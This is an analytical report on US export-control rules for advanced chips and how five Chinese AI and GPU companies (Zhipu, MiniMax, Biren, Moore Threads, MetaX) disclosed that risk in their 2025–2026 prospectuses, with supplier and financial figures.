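# US export-control risk in the prospectuses of Zhipu, MiniMax, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX, 2025–2026

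## The US rules and what a prospectus must say about them

Between November 2025 and January 2026, five Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies sold shares to the public for the first time. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and pay other companies to manufacture them. Zhipu and MiniMax train AI models and sell access to them. All five depend on advanced chips or on the factories that make them, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted Chinese access to both. Each company therefore had to explain the restrictions in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company's business and risks to potential investors.

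| Company | Business | Exchange | First day of trading | Money raised | On the US Entity List when trading began? | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | GPU design | Shanghai (STAR Market) | December 5, 2025 | about 8.0 billion yuan | Yes, since October 2023 | None known |
| MetaX | GPU design | Shanghai (STAR Market) | December 17, 2025 | about 4.2 billion yuan | No | None known |
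| Biren | GPU design | Hong Kong | January 2, 2026 | about HK$5.6 billion | Yes, since October 2023 | None known |
| Zhipu | AI models | Hong Kong | January 8, 2026 | about HK$4.35 billion | Yes, since January 2025 | None known |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong | January 9, 2026 | about HK$4.8 billion | No | None known |

The amounts are before costs and leave out any extra shares sold after trading began.

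### What an Entity List designation does

The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with items covered by US export rules unless they have a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, keeps the list as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to add. It needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023), the notice that added Biren and Moore Threads.

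The legal duty falls on suppliers. Anyone who wants to export or re-export an item "subject to the EAR" in a deal involving a designated company, or to hand one over inside China, must first apply for a licence. For Biren, Moore Threads and Zhipu the requirement covers every such item, so it reaches ordinary equipment and software that another Chinese company could buy freely. Most of the usual licence exceptions disappear too. BIS then judges the application under a "presumption of denial": officials start from a refusal and the supplier has to change their minds. (Buying the company's shares is a separate matter. The Entity List governs goods, software and technology.)

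The foreign direct product rule can make even a chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company subject to the EAR. Under this rule, BIS treats a foreign-made item as subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product.

Suppose a designated company in Shanghai is fabless, meaning that it designs chips but owns no factory. It sends a finished design to a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) outside China. Although no part of the order passes through the United States, the finished chip is subject to the EAR because some of the foundry's machines are American or use American technology. The foundry therefore needs a US licence to deliver the chip, whatever its speed, and BIS will presumably refuse.

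Foundries have little room to avoid the licence requirement by buying non-US machines. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that producing advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. The requirement also applies on paper to a Chinese foundry with American machines, since deliveries within China count, but it is unclear whether BIS could enforce it there.

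BIS has written several versions of the foreign direct product rule. The one relevant to Biren and Moore Threads applies to a designated company only if its entry is marked "footnote 4".

### The notices of October 2023 and January 2025

The 2023 notice took effect on October 17 of that year and added 13 Chinese entities. Seven have "Biren" in their names and three have "Moore Thread". The other three are Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology, Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. Thompson Hine's memo *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023) describes all 13 as two companies and their subsidiaries, but BIS did not assign the last three to either group, and their affiliation isn't clear from their names alone. All 13 entries carry footnote 4.

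The reason BIS gave for all of them was that they were involved in developing advanced computing chips. It wrote that such chips can supply AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. BIS based its argument on what the chips make possible and did not accuse either company of a particular sale to the Chinese military. By that reasoning, any Chinese company that designs a good enough AI chip could be listed.

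Zhipu's designation followed on January 16, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, names ten entities from the group, led by Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and gives "Zhipu AI" as an alias. BIS gave a more direct reason this time, writing that the ten advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research." Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

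The Zhipu entries require a licence for all items subject to the EAR, again with a presumption of denial, but none of them carries footnote 4. Zhipu's designation therefore covers less than Biren's, because it does not extend to foreign-made goods through the footnote 4 version of the foreign direct product rule. The difference is small for the purchase Zhipu cares about most, because the most powerful AI chips need a licence for any buyer in China.

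### Controls that apply without a designation

That licence requirement dates from October 2022 and depends on the chip's performance. The main measure is total processing performance, the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The threshold is 4,800, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's memo *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside them could train AI models almost as well as controlled chips. Smaller chips can now be controlled if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

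The limit stops Zhipu and MiniMax from ordering the best American chips. It also stops a foreign foundry from making an equally fast chip for MetaX, because BIS applies a version of the foreign direct product rule to chips above the threshold, whichever Chinese company is the customer.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, 2026, moved certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Sales must also comply with the controls on particular end users, including the Entity List, so the change helps MiniMax more than Zhipu. The rule took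 effect about a week after both companies had started trading, too late for either prospectus to cover it.

Fast processors are of limited use without fast memory, so most advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Nearly all of it comes from three non-Chinese companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In December 2024 BIS brought HBM under export controls with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm summary, counts eight new control categories and eight revised ones across HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software, and notes that BIS extended its jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. A Chinese chip designer that is free of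 any designation and has a foundry willing to make its processor can therefore still lack the memory to finish the product.

The foundry rule of January 2025 addresses foundries' reliance on customers to state how powerful a chip would be. Customers could lie, or they could order a modest-looking chip and have another company package several pieces into something much faster. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit.

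BIS therefore reversed the burden. It now presumes that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if the foundry makes it on a "16/14 nanometre" process or anything finer, or uses transistors with a non-planar (three-dimensional) structure. As first published, the rule offered three ways to defeat the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies or meets the test for an "authorised" designer. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot qualify by either path.
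- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM the ceiling rises to 35 billion for deliveries in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same attestation.

The transistor count is an estimate, made by multiplying transistor density by chip area and adding up the results for every chip in the package. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres, which is small for a data-centre GPU. Splitting the design into several chips in the same package therefore doesn't lower the count.

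An undesignated Chinese designer such as MetaX could thus avoid the licence requirement only through packaging, and only for smaller chips. Biren and Moore Threads need a licence even for small chips because of footnote 4.

Two later changes affect the foundry rule. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status, which does not help Chinese companies. On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a change that could hurt them. It cut the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips, including China. The ways that remain depend on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim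 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). MetaX may now need a licence for a chip it could have had made abroad without one in 2025.

The November rule also closed a gap that mattered to model developers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a foreign data centre, chips that it could not import, and this was still the position when Zhipu and MiniMax wrote their prospectuses. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a modest cluster by current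 standards. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

### The suspended affiliates rule

An Entity List notice names particular legal entities, so it can miss a subsidiary that BIS overlooked or that the company set up later. BIS tried to close this gap on September 30, 2025 with its affiliates rule. According to BIS (2025), the rule automatically applies restrictions to any entity that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by designated entities. Stakes are added together, so a company that is 30 percent owned by one designated entity and 20 percent by another falls under the rule. Restrictions pass from owners to the companies they own, so a Biren subsidiary would inherit Biren's restrictions but an investor in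 Biren would not.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that it would return automatically a year later unless BIS acted. A few days before that deadline, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES linked the extension to the truce between the two governments in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). As of early December 2026, the suspension has about five weeks left. All five companies began trading during the suspension, so for Biren, Moore Threads and Zhipu, the status of an unnamed subsidiary was a risk that could return on a known date.

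### Disclosure in Hong Kong and Shanghai

How much a company told investors about its export-control risk depended partly on where it sold its shares. Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax chose Hong Kong, where a prospectus must give investors the information they need for an informed assessment and directors can be liable for misleading statements. Lawyers therefore include nearly everything. The risk factors chapter, which describes what could harm the company or its investors, often runs to dozens of pages. The company may describe a risk and argue in the same passage that the harm will be small.

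Hong Kong's exchange also has guidance on sanctions, which it first issued as a letter in 2019 and later moved into its Guide for New Listing Applicants. An applicant has to work out whether its dealings could expose the company, its investors or the exchange to sanctions, and describe the risk and its safeguards in the prospectus. Companies usually hire specialist lawyers for this and report the lawyers' conclusions, so the legal interpretation a reader gets comes from lawyers the company pays.

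Moore Threads and MetaX listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national securities regulator, prescribes what their prospectuses must contain. Its 2023 standard calls for companies to describe specific risks, with numbers where possible, and forbids them to include countermeasures or competitive advantages in the risk section. The section is therefore short, and readers have to look elsewhere for how the company plans to cope.

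The inquiry reply is often the best place to find what a company discloses about export-control risk. Shanghai's reviewers send each applicant written questions, and the exchange publishes the answers. Because the reviewers choose the questions, a company may have to discuss its dependence on a supplier in far more detail than it chose to in the prospectus.

Mainland Chinese rules still let an applicant withhold state secrets, and commercial secrets whose release would seriously damage the company, if it justifies the omission. An applicant has an obvious reason to withhold the name of a foundry that still accepts its orders, since publishing it could draw BIS's attention to the foundry. Hong Kong prospectuses also withhold names, usually by using labels such as "Supplier A". A missing name in a Shanghai or Hong Kong prospectus is therefore weak evidence about whether the supplier is Chinese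 or foreign, or whether supply is secure.

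## Biren and Moore Threads: two chip designers on the Entity List

BIS added Biren and Moore Threads to the Entity List in the same October 2023 notice, for the same reason and with the same footnote 4 designation. When the companies went public two years later, Biren set out the law at length in its Hong Kong prospectus and concluded that the designation had done it no material harm. Moore Threads covered the subject in three sentences in its Shanghai prospectus and warned that in an extreme case its revenue could drop sharply.

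Some of the contrast comes from the exchanges' rules, which let Biren argue its case alongside the risk disclosure but did not let Moore Threads do the same. Neither description fits the companies' own figures very well. Sales have grown quickly at both, so the designation has not crippled them, but both have tied up far more money in supplies than they used to.

### The companies behind the 13 names

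Three of the 13 entries in BIS's notice had no obvious owner, but the two prospectuses link them to Biren and Moore Threads. Biren acknowledges that the notice covers its parent company, Shanghai Biren Technology, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, and seven subsidiaries in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Zhuhai. One of these subsidiaries, Shanghai Xinzhili Enterprise Development, was formerly called Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. Moore Threads lists Light Cloud (Hangzhou) and Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) as companies in which it holds a stake but not control. Eight of the entries are therefore for Biren's group and five are for Moore Threads and its associates.

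Many subsidiaries are also not on the Entity List. Biren wholly owns RidgeStone Technology in Delaware and Shanghai Aoyan Technology, neither of which is among the eight. It founded Aoyan on November 7, 2023, three weeks after the designation. Moore Threads has nine wholly owned subsidiaries. Only three entries carry its name, and one of those is the parent, so at least seven of the nine are not listed.

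Biren's US lawyers, Jacobson Burton Kelley, advised that its Entity List designation did not apply to unlisted subsidiaries as long as they were legally independent. The affiliates rule of September 2025 changed that. According to Grigg (2025), in *BIS issues "Affiliates Rule," aka the BIS 50%-Rule*, a subsidiary covered by the rule also inherits its owner's footnote. Biren's unlisted subsidiaries would therefore be subject to footnote 4 and its foreign direct product rule.

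The lawyers nevertheless advised that neither the designation nor the affiliates rule would materially affect the group. Biren says this is because its subsidiaries that are not on the Entity List do not buy items subject to the EAR and have no plans to. It expects no material effect even after BIS's suspension of the rule ends, provided the rule stays much the same.

However, outsiders can't check what the subsidiaries buy. The assurance also leaves open the possibility that the parent company receives controlled items without importing anything, since footnote 4 can also cover chips from a Chinese foundry.

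### Biren's loss of TSMC

In 2022 Biren unveiled the BR100, a chip it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. Biren's Entity List designation then prevented it from using TSMC, the leading foundry, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*.

The performance threshold that BIS set in October 2022 probably kept Biren from having the BR100 made abroad a year before the company's designation. An H100 scores more than three times that threshold, so if Biren's claim was correct, a foreign foundry would already have needed a licence to make the BR100 for any Chinese customer. Because of footnote 4, the designation in October 2023 also removed Biren's fallback of ordering slower chips from TSMC.

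Biren's current products use the BR106 and BR110 chip designs, and a faster model, the BR166, combines two BR106 chips in one package. Biren says its suppliers are mainly raw-material suppliers and contract manufacturers in China. All its revenue up to mid-2025 also came from China, so the Entity List designation threatened its supplies much more than its sales.

Biren's designated companies may keep using anything they obtained before October 17, 2023, but they need an export licence to get more of it or newer versions. This particularly affects their use of electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out and check chips. An old copy keeps working but becomes less useful over time, because software makers update their tools for each new manufacturing process. Much the same is true of licensed designs, the ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers buy. Biren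 acknowledges that it depends on outside suppliers for tools and support, and that it pays licence fees for designs. Buying through a reseller doesn't avoid the restriction, which applies whenever a designated company is the buyer, consignee or end user.

Biren says it has signed agreements with Chinese suppliers or developed its own substitutes for everything its designated companies used to buy that was, or might be, subject to the EAR. It says the substitutes have not materially weakened its products, delayed their launch or disrupted research, and that local suppliers cost less and give better support. It also says that no investor or customer has left because of the designation, and that it knows of no lawsuit over it.

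Loyal customers and a lack of lawsuits are weak evidence that Biren can get chips made. The claim about performance is directly relevant but hard to test, since nobody knows what Biren would be selling today if it still had TSMC. Biren's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold) fell from 76.4% in 2023 to 53.2% in 2024 and 31.9% in the first half of 2025. Biren attributes this to a changing product mix, particularly more sales of an entry-level card in 2025. That is plausible for a company with so few customers, but it also means that the margin is not evidence of the claimed cost savings.

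Biren came to depend more on its largest supplier, which accounted for 19.6% of its purchases in 2023, 32.0% in 2024, 34.9% in the first half of 2025 and 29.1% for 2025 as a whole, according to Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). This may be because few Chinese companies can do the work, or because Biren had begun to produce in volume, which would increase manufacturing's share of its spending whether or not it was on the Entity List.

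### The reported loss of 108.7 million yuan

Biren lost 1,744 million yuan in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*, the designation "contributed to a 108.7 million yuan loss that year", a figure that could easily be mistaken for the company's whole loss. Research and development cost 886 million yuan, and finance costs, mostly an accounting charge for investors' right to sell back their shares, came to 616 million.

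The 108.7 million yuan is a single line in the income statement, a special loss on certain assets, and equals about 6% of the year's total loss. The line is empty for 2022, 2024 and the first half of 2025. Biren could have had a one-off loss like this in the year of its designation if, say, it had paid for goods that its suppliers could no longer deliver. But Biren does not state the cause in that line, so a link to the Entity List is only plausible.

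The Tom's Hardware article is also unreliable on Biren's accounts. It puts the loss for the first half of 2025 at nearly 9 billion yuan, but the prospectus gives 1.6 billion. The larger figure is probably the amount by which Biren's liabilities exceeded its assets, which was 9.0 billion yuan in June 2025.

### Moore Threads' three sentences

Moore Threads' final prospectus, dated November 28, 2025, opens with eight major risk warnings. The third, after the company's losses and possible delisting, covers the Entity List. This warning is three sentences long and is the whole risk factor, since the risk chapter only refers back to it.

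Moore Threads opens its warning by saying that its Entity List designation places certain limits on buying American production materials, and on buying or using design IP and development tools that contain US technology. The limit on use goes further than Biren's account, which says companies may keep using what they already had, though Moore Threads may only have been thinking of software licences that need renewal. The warning does not mention foundries, the suppliers a chip designer can least do without.

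Moore Threads then writes that it has actively adjusted its supply chain, but that changing suppliers may bring extra costs because the industry is highly specialised and has high technical barriers. It gives no amount and mentions a countermeasure, both of which seem inconsistent with the mainland disclosure standard. The company ends the passage by saying that the United States or other countries may tighten their restrictions further, and it mentions the sharp fall in revenue there.

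Moore Threads gives figures on its suppliers in a separate warning from the Entity List passage, which lacks them. Its five largest suppliers accounted for 48.0% of purchases in 2023, 62.6% in 2024 and 52.7% in the first half of 2025. The share it bought from related parties, meaning companies with ties to it through ownership or management, rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 6.6% in 2023 and 36.4% in 2024, then fell to 27.5% in the first half of 2025. The company warns that it may be unable to make its products if these suppliers fail to deliver and it can't find others.

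Moore Threads' related-party purchases jumped in 2024, the first full year after the designation. The company may well have turned to businesses it already knew after losing foreign suppliers, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Its revenue also more than tripled that year, which could explain some of the increase.

### Moore Threads' prepayments

Moore Threads also warned investors about its prepayments to suppliers, which grew almost fifteenfold in the 18 months to June 2025.

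| Date | Prepayments (million yuan) | Share of current assets | Inventory (million yuan) | Revenue for the period (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 47.5 | 3.6% | 251.3 | 46.1 (year) |
| End of 2023 | 76.1 | 4.8% | 275.0 | 124.0 (year) |
| End of 2024 | 567.1 | 8.4% | 647.0 | 438.5 (year) |
| End of June 2025 | 1,134.9 | 17.0% | 511.9 | 701.8 (half-year) |

The company gives two causes: its business was growing fast and needed more materials, and "changes in the internal and external environment" meant it had to follow industry practice by ordering ahead and paying part of the price up front. It does not mention the Entity List here, although "external environment" is vague enough to include it.

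Moore Threads' revenue multiplied by 3.5 in 2024 and its prepayments by 7.4, so sales growth can't account for all of that year's rise in prepayments. But prepayments were already large relative to revenue before the designation. At the end of 2022 they slightly exceeded the whole year's revenue, while the June 2025 figure equals between 76% and 93% of the revenue the company forecast for 2025. Sales in 2022 were tiny and make a poor baseline, but the comparison does suggest that an expanding chip designer can build up large prepayments without a BIS designation. MetaX, which has no designation, also stockpiled.

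The designation may still have made matters worse, because a supplier can ask for better terms from a customer with few alternatives. The prospectus figures are not enough to separate that effect from ordinary growth or a general shortage of manufacturing capacity.

Moore Threads' export-control risk now lies in its prepayments to suppliers. In the first half of 2025 its inventory fell by about a fifth while prepayments doubled, so it was paying for goods it did not yet have. The company warns that it may have to write off part of the money if a supplier gets into serious trouble or cannot deliver for reasons beyond its control. New US restrictions on a Chinese foundry could be one such reason.

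### How supply has held up since

Moore Threads' spending plan for the 8 billion yuan it raised shows most clearly how it intended to cope with US restrictions. It allocated about 2.5 billion to a new AI chip, another 2.5 billion to a graphics chip, 2.0 billion to a chip that combines AI with other functions, and the rest to working capital. The title of each chip project includes the phrase "independent and controllable", the usual Chinese term for technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. But the money is for designing the chips, and Moore Threads will still need another company to manufacture them.

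The company told investors that it could break even in 2027 at the earliest, on revenue of 5.98 billion yuan and a gross margin of 61%. That revenue is four times the upper end of its 2025 forecast, and reaching it will require a lot of manufacturing.

Moore Threads' revenue rose by 147.42% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Based on the prospectus figure for the first half of 2025, that is about 1.74 billion yuan, more than the company had forecast for the whole of 2025. One good half-year is limited evidence because sales are uneven: the third quarter of 2025 brought in only 83 million yuan, after 702 million in the first half. But Moore Threads could hardly have sold this much if its supplies had run out.

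Biren's recovery was steeper. Its revenue tripled to 1,035 million yuan in 2025 and was 1,236 million in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 59 million.

Growth on this scale does not prove that the designation is harmless, because US policy also helps these companies find customers. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's best chips have more reason to buy local ones, and Moore Threads credits part of its growth to the faster switch to domestic products. An industry forecast in Biren's prospectus projects that Chinese companies' share of the country's AI chip market will rise from about 20% in 2024 to about 60% in 2029. A designated company can gain from that shift and still pay more for its supplies, or make worse chips, than it would have without the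 designation.

Biren has tied up more money in securing its supplies. In its annual report, it promised strategic partnerships and a wider range of suppliers, and adopted "manufactured in China" as part of its mission. By the end of June 2026, it said it had secured ample capacity across the key parts of its supply chain, but it did not name a supplier. Over six months, its inventory had risen 28% to 1,215 million yuan, and its prepayments for inventory and services had more than tripled, from about 465 million to 1,534 million. Together, the two items equal almost two years of Biren's cost of sales at that half-year's rate, although some of the prepayments are for services rather than chips.

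The headline estimate in Biren's prospectus was that its 3,288 million yuan of cash and similar assets would last 31.6 months without any money from the listing. This assumed that Biren would keep using cash at its average rate from 2022 to 2024, because the company argued that new sales would cover later increases in spending. In the first half of 2025, it used 227 million yuan a month, about twice that average, mainly because it was paying in advance for materials. At that rate, the cash would have lasted between 14 and 15 months.

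In July 2026, Biren sold new shares for HK$7.04 billion after costs, more than it had raised when it listed in January. It set aside 60% of the money to produce and sell its next generation of chips. It had already spent 63% of the listing money it had budgeted for chip development through the end of 2029.

Biren's listing largely excluded US investors. The company had told them that an October 2024 US Treasury rule would bar them from investing unless an exception applied, and it offered the shares only outside the United States. Judging by the two sales, it raised enough money from other investors.

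Biren Technology has also become less explicit about being on the Entity List. Its prospectus summary listed this as a separate main risk, directly after a general warning about export controls and sanctions. About three months later, Biren was still on the list, but the risk summary in its annual report kept the general warning, dropped the specific one and referred readers to the prospectus for details.

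Biren's next generation of chips, the BR20X series, will strain its supply chain more than current sales do. The series needs a foundry, up-to-date design tools and, because Biren promises more memory capacity and bandwidth, a good supply of advanced memory. Biren planned to launch it in 2026 and, in its half-year results, described the new products as on track for launch and production, so they were not yet on sale by mid-year.

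## MetaX: a chip designer exposed through its suppliers

MetaX was not on the Entity List when its shares began trading in December 2025, and no later addition had come to light by December 2026. The risk chapters of its June 2025 draft prospectus and its 2026 half-year report mention no designation, and MetaX could hardly have left one out, since Moore Threads disclosed its own on the same exchange. The suspended affiliates rule is also unlikely to apply to MetaX, because designated owners would have to hold half the company between them. Before the listing, its founder, Chen Weiliang, controlled 22.94% of the votes and the other stakes were scattered.

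US controls still affect MetaX because it needs advanced foundries and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the rules on both apply to sales to any Chinese chip designer.

### The supply-chain warning

MetaX's draft prospectus of June 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）*, lists "supply chain security" third among seven major risks. MetaX wrote that it had worked with some suppliers outside mainland China, a category that includes Taiwan. It added that its HBM, its EDA tools and some of the designs it licenses for connecting a chip to other hardware come mainly from producers outside the mainland.

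MetaX wrote that it currently faces restrictions on advanced foundry services and HBM supply because of US government policy. It was describing restrictions already in effect, whereas most risk factors describe something that might happen.

MetaX added that some of its suppliers have few or no competitors, and that Chinese substitutes of the same quality would be hard to develop quickly. It did not name a US rule or quantify the harm.

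MetaX also did not warn that BIS might list it. This is a serious omission, because BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads for the same work that MetaX does.

This warning appeared in a draft prospectus, which has no legal force in the sale of shares. Huatai United Securities, the investment bank that sponsored the listing, later repeated the warning almost word for word in *关于沐曦集成电路（上海）股份有限公司2025年度持续督导跟踪报告* (2026), a follow-up report on MetaX's first year-end as a listed company.

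### Companies A to E

The draft prospectus lists MetaX's five largest suppliers for each period. The table gives purchases in millions of yuan, with the share of all purchases in brackets. A dash means the supplier was not in the top five.

| Supplier | Main purchases | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | HBM | 8.0 (44.3%) | 63.6 (34.3%) | 326.8 (29.9%) | 92.1 (45.8%) |
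| Company B | Outsourced processing | – | – | 59.2 (5.4%) | 17.6 (8.8%) |
| Company C | Wafers, processing | – | – | – | 15.3 (7.6%) |
| Company D | Wafers, processing | – | 56.7 (30.6%) | 398.0 (36.4%) | – |
| Company E | Wafers, processing | 7.6 (41.9%) | 36.5 (19.7%) | – | – |
| Wansi Information Technology | Hardware and accessories | – | 13.5 (7.3%) | 142.6 (13.0%) | 50.0 (24.9%) |
| Huanhong Electronics (Kunshan) | Processing, components | – | 5.8 (3.1%) | 72.1 (6.6%) | 13.6 (6.8%) |

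MetaX named the companies that sell it hardware and components, but not those that supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips. Unnamed suppliers accounted for 72% of its purchases in 2024 and 62% in early 2025. US rules matter most for HBM and wafers, but the missing names don't show which suppliers are foreign.

Company A's share rose from 29.9% to 45.8% mainly because MetaX bought far fewer wafers. MetaX's spending on HBM rose only slightly, from an average of 82 million yuan per quarter in 2024 to 92 million in the quarter, so the higher share overstates any growth in its dependence on HBM. MetaX was still receiving HBM just after BIS brought the memory under export controls, possibly from earlier orders or from stock already in China. It describes the foreign producers as the "ultimate" suppliers, so Company A may be a distributor.

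Company D is the more worrying case. It was the largest supplier in 2024 and then dropped out of the top five. All the suppliers outside the top five together received about 12 million yuan that quarter, whereas Company D alone had averaged about 100 million a quarter in 2024. Purchases from it therefore fell by at least 87%, and Company C's 15 million yuan was far too little to make up the difference.

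Company D probably made the C500, MetaX's main product. Company E was the only wafer supplier among MetaX's top five suppliers in 2022, shortly before MetaX's first chip, the N100, went into volume production. Company D joined the top five in 2023, and volume production of the C500 began in February 2024. MetaX later discontinued the N100, and Company E dropped out of the top five. The dates match well, but MetaX does not say which foundry made which chip.

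BIS issued its foundry rule in January 2025, in the same quarter that Company D dropped out. If Company D is a foreign foundry, the rule could have stopped its deliveries. This is an inference from timing, and there are also ordinary explanations: MetaX had just built up a large stock, foundries deliver in batches, and three months is a short period. Company E's earlier disappearance also shows that MetaX can change wafer suppliers for other reasons.

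MetaX's exchange-rate losses are weak evidence of where its suppliers were. The company buys several materials, software products and outsourced services from outside the mainland, mostly in US dollars. It lost 18.7 million yuan on exchange rates in 2024 but made small gains in 2022, 2023 and early 2025. Large purchases in dollars would explain the 2024 loss, and Companies A and D accounted for two-thirds of that year's purchases. But the loss does not show whether either company charged in dollars.

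MetaX did not run out of chips, whatever happened to Company D. It had sold more than 25,000 GPUs by March 2025 and more than 55,000 by the end of the year, according to Huatai United Securities. Its inventory rose by about two-thirds over the same nine months. Existing stock alone can't explain both increases, so MetaX must have kept receiving large quantities of materials from at least one supplier.

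### The cost of buying ahead

MetaX prepared for shortages by buying early. It told investors that it had built up "strategic" stocks in 2024 because of geopolitics, and that it paid wafer and HBM suppliers a large share of the price in advance.

| Date | Prepayments (million yuan) | Inventory (million yuan) | Operating cash flow for the period (million yuan) | Revenue for the period (million yuan) |
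|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 51.8 | 17.7 | −665 (year) | 0.4 (year) |
| End of 2023 | 331.2 | 187.3 | −1,017 (year) | 53.0 (year) |
| End of 2024 | 889.9 | 868.4 | −2,148 (year) | 743.1 (year) |
| End of March 2025 | 1,107.3 | 890.3 | −531 (quarter) | 320.4 (quarter) |
| End of 2025 | 834.3 | 1,496.1 | −1,260 (year) | 1,644.1 (year) |
| End of June 2026 | 2,196.1 | 1,431.9 | −1,297 (half-year) | 1,323.6 (half-year) |

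MetaX attributed its 2024 cash outflow of 2.15 billion yuan to stockpiling, operating losses and the delay before customers paid. Prepayments and inventory together grew by 1.24 billion yuan that year, equal to more than half of the outflow. Some of that growth would have happened without stockpiling, because sales were multiplying.

By March 2025 MetaX's prepayments had reached 1.11 billion yuan, about the same as Moore Threads' three months later. They made up 11% of current assets, down from 26% at the end of 2024. The share fell even though prepayments had grown, because MetaX had just raised 8.6 billion yuan from private investors, so the drop is little evidence of lower risk.

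MetaX warned that it could lose money if the goods did not arrive or were "further" delayed. The word suggests that some deliveries were already late.

Stockpiles can also go out of date. MetaX wrote off 91.7 million yuan of inventory in 2024, mainly stock related to the discontinued N100. Materials bought for the C500 could likewise lose value as customers move to its successor.

### The C600 and the move to Chinese suppliers

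MetaX's longer-term plan is to design chips that Chinese suppliers can make. The draft prospectus describes two chips, the C600 and the C700, as based on a domestic supply chain, but neither was on sale at the time. The C500 series, which is not described that way, brought in 97% of revenue from MetaX's main business in 2024 and 98% in the first quarter of 2025.

The listing raised 3.90 billion yuan after costs. MetaX assigned 841 million yuan to its second generation of general-purpose GPUs, which includes the C600, and 1.618 billion to the third. Like Moore Threads, MetaX is using this money to develop chips, not to build factories.

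MetaX presented the C600 in July 2025 and started volume production in May 2026, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Global Times also reported that MetaX had begun volume sales. Neither source gives the number of chips. Because volume production started less than two months before the half-year ended, most of the 1.32 billion yuan in half-year revenue probably came from older products.

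MetaX's half-year revenue was 45% higher than a year earlier, but growth slowed from 75% in the first quarter to about 28% in the second. Growth may have slowed because customers were waiting for the C600, because MetaX was short of older chips, or because large orders came in other quarters. The half-year net profit of 612 million yuan included 887 million yuan of gains in the value of financial assets, so it does not indicate how well chips were selling. Without one-off items, MetaX lost 49 million yuan.

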